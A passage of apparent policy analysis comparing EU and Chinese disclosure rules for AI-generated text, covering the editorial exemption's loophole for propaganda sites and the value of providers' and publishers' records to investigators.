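Of these rules, only the EU's exemption for providers depends on whether the meaning changed. But it only determines whether the text needs a mark, and a provider would have to compare each output with its input to apply it precisely. Marking everything, including faithful translations, is easier.

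The editorial exemption doesn't distinguish between the three rewrites. A newspaper that carefully checks a machine-written summary doesn't have to label it, which is reasonable because somebody is answerable for mistakes. But a propaganda site could name an editor, have that person approve the reversed sentence and claim the same exemption. The disclosure rule doesn't require the reviewer to find the text accurate, although other laws, such as those on defamation, may apply.

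If everyone followed the labelling rules, readers in China would see the same label on the reversed sentence as on an accurate machine-written story. Neither country's AI rules would require a label if a reporter reversed the sentence by hand.

The records may be more useful than the labels for investigating deception. Investigators could use an EU publisher's file to identify who approved a misleading rewrite, or a Chinese provider's log to identify the customer who received one without a label.
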